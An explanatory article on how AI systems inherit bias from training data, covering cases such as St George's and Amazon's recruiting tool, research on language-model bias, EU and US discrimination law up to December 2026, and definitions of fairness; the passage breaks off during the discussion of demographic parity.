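# Bias inherited from training data: what fairness requirements can and cannot demand of a deployed AI system

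## How does an AI system come to repeat bias from its training data?

Bias inherited from training data is an AI system's tendency to reproduce unfair patterns in the records or texts it learned from. It matters most where organisations use such systems to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to, whose benefit claim to investigate, or whom to release before trial. It can occur without anyone intending it, even in a system that is accurate on average.

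Computer programs were repeating human bias long before today's AI systems. Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied closely how the admissions staff chose applicants to interview and developed a program to do the same. By 1979 its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. It also gave women and applicants from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview solely because of their sex or race. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (1988), stressed that the program had added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". A minister told the UK Parliament (1988) that the school had accepted the allegations against it as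 proven.

At St George's, people worked out the selectors' habits, but in supervised learning, the usual method behind systems that score people, a training algorithm does this. Developers collect past cases, each with features and a label. The features are facts available when someone made the decision, such as years of experience or the words in a CV. The label is the recorded outcome the system should predict, such as "hired" or "repaid". The algorithm searches for a function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y) over all the cases. Here x is the features, y is the label, and J is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Given a new person's features, the function returns a score. The organisation then picks a cutoff and invites, or lends to, the people who score above it.

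The training penalty depends only on how closely the model's outputs match the labels. If a prejudiced panel produced the labels, a model that copies the prejudice will score better in training than one that does not.

### How the bias gets in

Historical bias arises when data accurately record unfair decisions or an unfair world, as at St George's. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a credit model trained on records from years of redlining, lenders' refusal to serve minority neighbourhoods, might turn down creditworthy minority applicants while maximising the lender's overall profit. Better measurement does not correct this bias, because the data are already accurate. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when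 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Results showing 5% women would have been accurate, but data alone cannot determine whether they would have been acceptable.

A label can also be a poor measure of what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used American system for finding patients who needed extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict health care costs. Unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5. Cost was easy to measure and measured well, and it would have passed a conventional validity check, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* observes.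 More data tends to average out random errors in a label, but not errors that differ between groups, which are known as label bias.

Bias can also arise when some groups are largely missing from the data. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India.

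Different sources of bias need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails too often on women. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates women low. Collecting more women's files doesn't help him, because the new files contain the same skewed ratings.

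In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of underrepresentation and wrong labels by deliberately introducing faults into the training portions of seven standard datasets. They left the test portions unchanged and measured how often the resulting models correctly identified people with a good outcome in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. In Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points before any faults were introduced. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised it to 9. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners raised it to 21, and relabelling 80% raised it to 52.

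In six of eight tests where a fifth of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes were mislabelled, leaving that group out of training gave a smaller gap than training on the mislabelled records. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Still, the result goes against the common advice to fix unfairness by collecting more data on the groups that a system serves badly. It is weaker for images than for tables of records. In a set of chest scans, removing all the women widened the gap significantly, from 1 point to 6. Missing groups are a real fault, but probably a less serious one than mislabelling in the kind of data that employers and lenders hold.

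The remaining route is through a proxy, a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected characteristic. A bank's model that has never been given data on ethnicity can still give lower scores to everyone from a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic group.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not remove the bias

Leaving race, sex or age out of the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not prevent bias because other data can act as proxies for those traits. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is one example.

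Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on some 50,000 terms from CVs Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to CVs with verbs more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but could not be sure the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

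The story is limited as evidence about Amazon because it rests on five anonymous sources and bias was not the tool's only defect. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The story is still an excellent illustration of the mechanism, because an engineer who neutralises one of 50,000 terms removes only one clue among thousands.

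The chess club also shows why ordinary checks miss proxies. Few women have such a phrase on their CV, so its correlation with sex is weak across all applicants, yet nearly everyone who has it is a woman. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the American lender Upstart, therefore proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value instead of its average association. The test measures the strength of the clue by the Bayes factor, which is the odds of belonging to a group among people with that value divided by the odds in the whole population. A flat rule treats groups unequally. If a lender flags any value whose holders are at least 95% members of one group, the value needs a Bayes factor of at least 19 when that group makes up half the population, but about 614 when it makes up 3%, so the rule misses strong proxies for small minorities.

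Several features together can reveal a person's group even when no single feature does. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the protected characteristic from everything else in the data. Its area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for sex in Adult but only 0.69 for race in Compas, a set of American reoffending records. Because race was harder to predict, even relabelling every good outcome among Black defendants as bad did not significantly change the racial gap in Compas. Incorrect labels for one group hurt that group in particular only if the model can infer from the features who belongs to it. Otherwise, they lower the scores of both groups.

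Developers could also delete the proxies. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the most revealing features one after another weakened the effect of label bias. But many of the same features are legitimately relevant to the decision. The length of someone's credit history, for example, helps predict whether they will repay, but it also indicates how old they are. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes up an argument by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who concluded that withholding such features makes decisions less accurate for everyone.

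### How language models differ

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. The text has no column marked "sex" that they could delete. In post-training, they adjust the model using example answers and ratings of its output. An employer can then ask the finished model to assess a CV against a job description without needing any hiring records of its own.

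A language model picks up bias from its training text, starting early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models at different points in their training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and checked which version each model rated as more probable. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The preference also tracked how often the words occurred together in the model's training text. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that models learn stereotypes and ordinary usage by the same process, since both are patterns of words that occur together. If so, stereotypes will be hard to filter out, as the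 experiments with different mixtures of training text also suggest. Dropping Reddit from one mixture brought gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved race scores in opposite directions.

Post-training left these associations largely in place in the models that Yahia and colleagues studied, but it does change whether and how they show. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. When they asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons and negative traits, biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the post-trained one. When they only asked the model to match words, the share of answers pairing "black" with the negative items rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. With names such as DeShawn in place of "black", the post-trained model's figure dropped to 38.5%.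 The model seems to have processed "black" as a colour, so its training against racist answers did not take effect. That explanation also leaves open how much of the 91.4% concerns race.

In hiring tasks, the bias can change direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that post-trained models selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, whereas human employers in earlier field experiments had given Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. Both the models and the employers treated disabled candidates worse than others. Base models showed only small effects of race or disability, but they also hardly responded to qualifications, so post-training made the models more sensitive to both merit and group membership. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) traces a similar racial reversal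 across successive generations of models, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links post-training to consistently worse treatment of older applicants.

These shifts probably depend on what the post-training material covers. Wang and colleagues found that in the safety examples used for OLMo 3, whose training data are public, texts arguing for equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race. The reward models that developers often use to score answers during post-training can be uneven too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favoured text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured text that confirms stereotypes about gender and profession, so their average bias was near zero. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in stories a language model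 wrote about people whose gender the prompt did not specify. Each stage of post-training made a female character more likely, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted.

### A hiring tool in numbers

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The records list 500 of the A applicants and 300 of the B applicants as qualified. The tool selects 500 people from A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 300 from B, of whom 240 are. Five rates describe the tool's results.

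| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
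| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 400/500 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |

Qualified applicants from A and B are equally likely to be selected, and the same share of those selected from each group are qualified. But applicants from B are much less likely to be selected overall, and an unqualified applicant from A is more than twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified applicant from B. Every rate in the table except the selection rate also depends on which applicants the people who compiled the records counted as qualified.

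*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between bias, disparity and discrimination, which people often use as synonyms. Here, the 20-point gap in selection rates is a statistical disparity, a measured difference between the groups. Calling the tool biased adds the claim that it systematically and unfairly disadvantages group B. That may be true if past managers underrated people from B, or false if the job needs a licence that fewer of them hold. Equal selection rates would not show that the tool was unbiased either because, as Ferrara notes, a model can favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the totals match while individuals still face different rules.

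Unlawful discrimination is a legal finding. Under EU law, discrimination is direct when someone is treated less favourably on a protected ground, and indirect when an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A disparity like the one in the table may be enough for a court to presume discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

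## What does the law now demand of a deployed system?

As of December 2026, the EU and the United States forbid discrimination by AI systems in the same general terms as discrimination by people. Some newer rules also require organisations to look for bias, but hardly any of them specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups. The hiring tool described above selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the US Civil Rights Act contains a figure that settles whether that gap is too wide. A court would ask what causes the gap and whether the employer has a good enough reason for it.

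### Discrimination law in the EU

A case about electricity meters shows how EU judges approach proxies. To prevent tampering, the Bulgarian company CHEZ had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, compared with below two metres elsewhere. Residents of the district could not easily read them. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if CHEZ had acted for reasons relating to the residents' ethnic origin. If it had not, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The same two questions arise when a credit model uses postcodes.

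The answer determines which defence is available. An organisation can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, such as when a job genuinely requires a person of one sex, although the rules on age are looser. For indirect discrimination, it can offer an objective justification by showing that it was pursuing a legitimate aim and that its method was appropriate and necessary. Hiring competent staff is a legitimate aim, but the employer with the screening tool would still have to show that the scores are related to competence and that no other reasonable method would work as well while disadvantaging group B less.

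Claimants rarely have the records they need to prove any of this, which is why EU law can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not tell how their employer had calculated their pay. The Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant asked whom the company had hired instead. The court held that she had no right to the information, but that a judge could count the company's refusal to give it as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. Under these rulings, an employer that cannot explain its software takes a risk, but a rejected applicant still has no right to the software's selection rates.

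EU protection also depends on the characteristic and the setting. The equality directives cover race in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services. They cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment, although many national laws go further. A newer directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids discrimination on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability. Lenders may still offer different conditions where objective criteria justify them.

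### The AI Act and Article 4a

Discrimination law usually applies after someone has suffered a disadvantage. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on providers before they sell a system. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and several uses by police and courts.

Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete.

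To turn this into a calculation, an engineer must make several choices that the Act leaves open. What counts as prohibited discrimination depends on the case law on justification, which judges apply to one practice at a time after hearing the reasons for it. Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. The requirements on data quality would do little about historical bias, since admissions files like those at St George's could meet them. A provider would find the problem only by asking whether the decisions themselves had been fair. The duty to examine for bias seems to require this but does not specify how to do it.

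Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and make sure the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had wanted the date to depend on whether standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on a fixed one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI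 has been published* (2026), an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas.

The delay may last much longer for some products. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV-ranking tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 10 for years. Providers tend to retrain and update such tools often, so the effect of this exemption will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

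The Omnibus also dealt with a conflict between fairness and privacy. To measure whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently, a provider must know or estimate people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity and other "special categories", such as religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ban never restricted testing for bias against women or older people.

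The original Act had made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the Omnibus entered into force, so this permission arrived well before the duties it is meant to support. The conditions are strict:

- The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The Commission had proposed plain "necessity", and the Council and Parliament both raised the threshold.
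- Synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The organisation must limit reuse of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art security.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

As Cuatrecasas points out, Article 4a creates no obligation to look for bias. A company that uses an AI system outside the high-risk list may now collect data on ethnicity to test the system for bias, but it may also choose not to test at all.

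### Two kinds of claim in the United States

US law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact, and it gives intent more weight than European law does. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. An employer that added points for white applicants would be liable even if its workforce ended up balanced. If a model had learned by itself to mark down CVs containing "women's", as Amazon's did, a claimant would probably struggle to bring a disparate treatment claim, because nobody at the company had decided to treat women worse.

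The ban on disparate treatment also limits how an employer can respond to a gap it finds. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the groups were races, the owner of the hiring tool could not simply lower the cutoff for group B.

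Disparate impact law covers neutral practices. It began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements shut out far more Black candidates than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful anyway. Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII in 1991.

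A claim that goes to trial now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. With the hiring tool, an applicant from group B would point to selection rates of 30% and 50%.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

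The first step could be a serious obstacle with AI, because an applicant can hardly say which of 50,000 terms caused the gap. But Congress made an exception that happens to fit machine learning well. If a claimant can show that the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

For the second step, employers have relied since 1978 on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, one of the few numerical benchmarks in this body of law, but only as a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. They also describe how an employer can validate a test, for example with data showing that scores correlate significantly with important parts of the work. This standard would be hard to meet for a model trained on past hiring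 decisions. Even if the model accurately predicted whom past managers would have picked, the employer would still have to show that those people did the job better.

### What the federal government has withdrawn

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give enforcing it low priority. An executive order directs government staff but cannot repeal a statute, so this order's effect in a given field depends on whether disparate impact liability there comes from a statute or only from an agency's regulation.

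| Type of decision | Where disparate impact liability comes from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race, sex, religion or national origin | Text of Title VII, since 1991 | In force, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it |
| Hiring, by age | Supreme Court's reading of the age discrimination statute, 2005 | In force |
| Housing, including mortgages | Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act, 2015 | In force |
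| Other credit | Regulation B, with the meaning of the statute in dispute | Removed from the regulation on 21 July 2026; two lawsuits filed |
| Programmes that receive federal money | Regulations of individual agencies | Removed by the Justice and Education Departments |

The retreat has gone furthest in the last row. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include many schools, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices. Agencies had issued regulations that also prohibited disparate impact, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce them. The Justice Department removed its rule in December 2025, and the Education Department followed in July 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will now treat a school policy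 that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Supreme Court also held in 1976 that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely by affecting one race more than another. A public body whose risk scores disproportionately harm Black people may therefore face no federal claim unless someone can show that it intended the harm.

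The law on credit is more uncertain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and for decades Regulation B, which implements it, recognised an "effects test" that allowed claims based on outcomes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. As quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the Bureau reasoned that the Act does not mention disparate impact or contain the kind of language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. The test was originally based on the Act's legislative history.

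Lenders follow the new version of the rule until a court sets it aside, and no court has yet ruled on whether the bureau is right. Two advocacy groups sued in Washington in May 2026, along with BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that test lenders' models for discrimination. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in Boston's federal district on 29 October.

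In employment, the statute itself limits what the administration can do. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the commission had been applying them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on 9 June, concluded that they were not. The office kept the three steps but made each one much harder on applicants. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself, and no outside factor, caused the gap. Employers would only have to show that the practice rationally served a valid business purpose, and ordinary selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related. An alternative would have to work just as well at no greater cost,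 and if that was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

This is the executive branch's view, and it does not bind the courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, stresses that the opinion does not amend Title VII or override Supreme Court precedent, and that rejected applicants can still sue. State agencies can also enforce their own laws. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional.

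The EEOC has not finished repealing the Uniform Guidelines either. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Law360's undated *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the repeal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by early December. The federal government's personnel office has already dropped the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, 2026).

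Repeal could leave some employers worse off, because they would remain liable under the statute but lose the accepted method of proving their defence. National Law Review suggests that courts may still treat the old validation principles as persuasive, because those principles also reflect decades of testing science and case law. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyse selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, which might hinder audits of hiring tools more than repeal would.

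The commission moved faster to stop collecting workforce statistics. Since 1966, large employers had sent it annual counts of their employees by sex, race, ethnic group and type of job. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending these reports, arguing that they push employers to classify people by race and may encourage discrimination against those not considered minorities. On 8 December 2026 it voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports did not cover rejected applicants, so they could not show by themselves that a screening tool was biased, but investigators used them to decide which employers to look at. The EEOC can still demand such data from a company it is investigating, but it will have less information when choosing which companies to investigate.

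### Should unequal outcomes create liability?

The main argument against disparate impact liability is that it pushes employers into disparate treatment. An employer that sees a racial gap in its results knows it may be sued, and the surest protection is to equalize the results. The Office of Legal Counsel gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results, and the firefighters who would have been promoted sued instead. In the office's view, a government that may not discriminate by race also may not pressure private companies to do so.

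The office adds that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly everything an employer does is open to challenge. Proving that a test is valid is also expensive. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer must document 34 "essential" items to show that a test predicts performance.

Former leaders of the EEOC replied on 1 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 its text has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the office relied on a concurring opinion in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. It also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling about the racial make-up of voting districts, which they consider too different to apply to hiring. They also say the office offered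 no evidence that employers are making decisions by race to avoid being sued.

The New Haven case partly supports each side. The city discarded a test because of the racial pattern in its results, so the pressure is real. But the city lost, because the Supreme Court held that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence for expecting disparate impact liability before it takes such a step, and New Haven did not have one. Employers can therefore already be held liable for the overreaction that the Office of Legal Counsel fears. Neither the office nor its critics have measured how often employers overreact without being caught.

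Liability for outcomes is easier to defend for AI than for older selection methods, because there is so little intent to find. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, but a model that copies the prejudices of past managers has no motive, and the people who bought it may not have meant to discriminate either. The health care algorithm described earlier would fall under a different law, but it raises the same problem. Its developers did not set out to disadvantage Black patients, and predicting costs was a rational business decision. A rule about outcomes would have given someone a reason to ask why the algorithm predicted cost instead of illness, while a rule against intentional discrimination would not.

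Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, makes a similar case for hiring in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that under the Civil Rights Act, the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That is a sensible test for software even if one does not care about group statistics. The Amazon tool often recommended unqualified people, and a proper validation study would probably have exposed that as well as the bias.

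Both sides accept that a gap alone should not make an employer liable. If fewer people in group B have a licence that the job requires, the employer should win, and under the existing second step it does. The two sides disagree about how good the employer's reason has to be. That standard could decide a case about a model trained on past decisions, because the employer can nearly always say it was rational to look for people like those it had hired before, but may have no evidence that the model's scores predict good work.

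Even the office's narrow reading might constrain AI more than the office expected. It allows a court to infer discrimination when an employer refuses an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact. Alternatives to a written exam are expensive to develop and hard to compare, but developers can often train many versions of a model that are about equally accurate, and some may have smaller gaps between groups. An employer that knew of such a version and rejected it would find it hard to explain why. It is unsettled whether choosing a model partly for its racial results is itself disparate treatment, but the office insists that race must not motivate decisions, which suggests it would object.

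### When correcting bias counts as distortion

Two presidential orders from 2025 go further and treat some corrections of bias as a defect. The order of 23 July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs among the things to avoid. It places no duty on private employers, but it gives companies that also want to sell their models to the government a reason to be careful about how they adjust them.

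The order of 11 December targeted state laws. It claimed that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a different impact on protected groups. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. The order could not cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

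A ban on altering truthful outputs responds to a reasonable worry. If two groups really do repay loans at different rates, a lender forced to report equal risks would be reporting something false. But a model's output is only as truthful as its labels. The health care algorithm predicted costs accurately but was wrong about who was ill, so correcting it made it more truthful. Applying the ban requires a way to distinguish these two cases, and accuracy on the recorded data cannot provide one.

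### Colorado and other states

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious US attempt to create a general duty about bias in AI. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in both treatment and impact. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system every year, and courts would have presumed that those who did so had taken reasonable care. But the law set no limit on the gap between groups and let deployers choose their own measures.

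The Colorado law never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026 and passed a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires deployers to tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. It drops the earlier law's duty of care and yearly assessments. An applicant may learn that an automated system contributed to her rejection, and perhaps why, but not whether the system rejects women more often than men. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to the decision.

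Other states have set different rules, so an employer that hires nationally faces conflicting standards. Since January 2026, Illinois's civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. A Texas law that took effect on the same day prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate, but a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim and require employers to keep the data from automated decisions for four years.

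New York City's audit law comes closest to naming a measure of fairness. It requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools but sets no minimum ratio.

### Mobley v. Workday

Most of these laws put the main responsibility on the employer, which usually bought its software and may know little about how it works. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is testing whether the software provider can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability.

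Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent if they had delegated to its tools the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, and the discrimination statutes cover agents. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so Mobley's case rests on disparate impact, the kind of liability that the federal government is trying to narrow.

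In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of people aged 40 or over who had applied through its platform since September 2020. The group could be enormous, because Workday had told the court that its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during that period. In March 2026 the judge rejected the company's argument that the age statute allows disparate impact claims only from employees, not applicants. Federal appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that argument, so a higher court may disagree with her.

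The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion expressly excludes age claims, so it gives Workday little help with this part of the case. Workday may not need that help, because a defendant can win under the age statute by showing that its practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity.

These rulings decide who may sue and on what theory, not whether the tools discriminate. In the May 2025 ruling, the judge considered only whether the applicants had plausibly alleged that a common practice affected them. The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's scoring selects older applicants at a lower rate. They also have to show that the scoring caused their rejections, when employers may have rejected many of the same people through their own screening questions or by reading their CVs. To show this, they will need records of each applicant's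 age and score, and of what the employer did next.

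## Which definitions of fairness could a requirement name, and why can one system not meet them all?

Even if the Workday plaintiffs obtain every applicant's age, score and result, they will still need a definition of fairness to decide which rates to compare. Researchers have proposed dozens, and a law or a purchasing contract could name any of them. Most of the debate concerns six: demographic parity, equal error rates, predictive parity, calibration, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Each addresses a reasonable complaint. But when groups have different base rates, some of these definitions conflict, so a system that makes any mistakes cannot satisfy all six.

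### Definitions that compare groups

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y is the label (1 for "qualified") and D is the decision (1 for "selected"). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that someone in group A is selected.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity addresses the complaint that an employer turns one group away more often, and the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it. The formula does not use the label, so a tester can apply it when nobody trusts the records. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) describes the debate. Supporters say that equal outcomes may stop an algorithm from perpetuating a disadvantage reflected in the data. Critics reply that a perfectly accurate system would fail the test whenever base rates differ between groups,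 and that calling such a system unfair would be odd.

Demographic parity can also be too weak. An employer could interview 30% of each group but pick the best applicants from A and the worst from B, perhaps to show that people from B perform badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists this among the abuses that equal selection rates fail to prevent.

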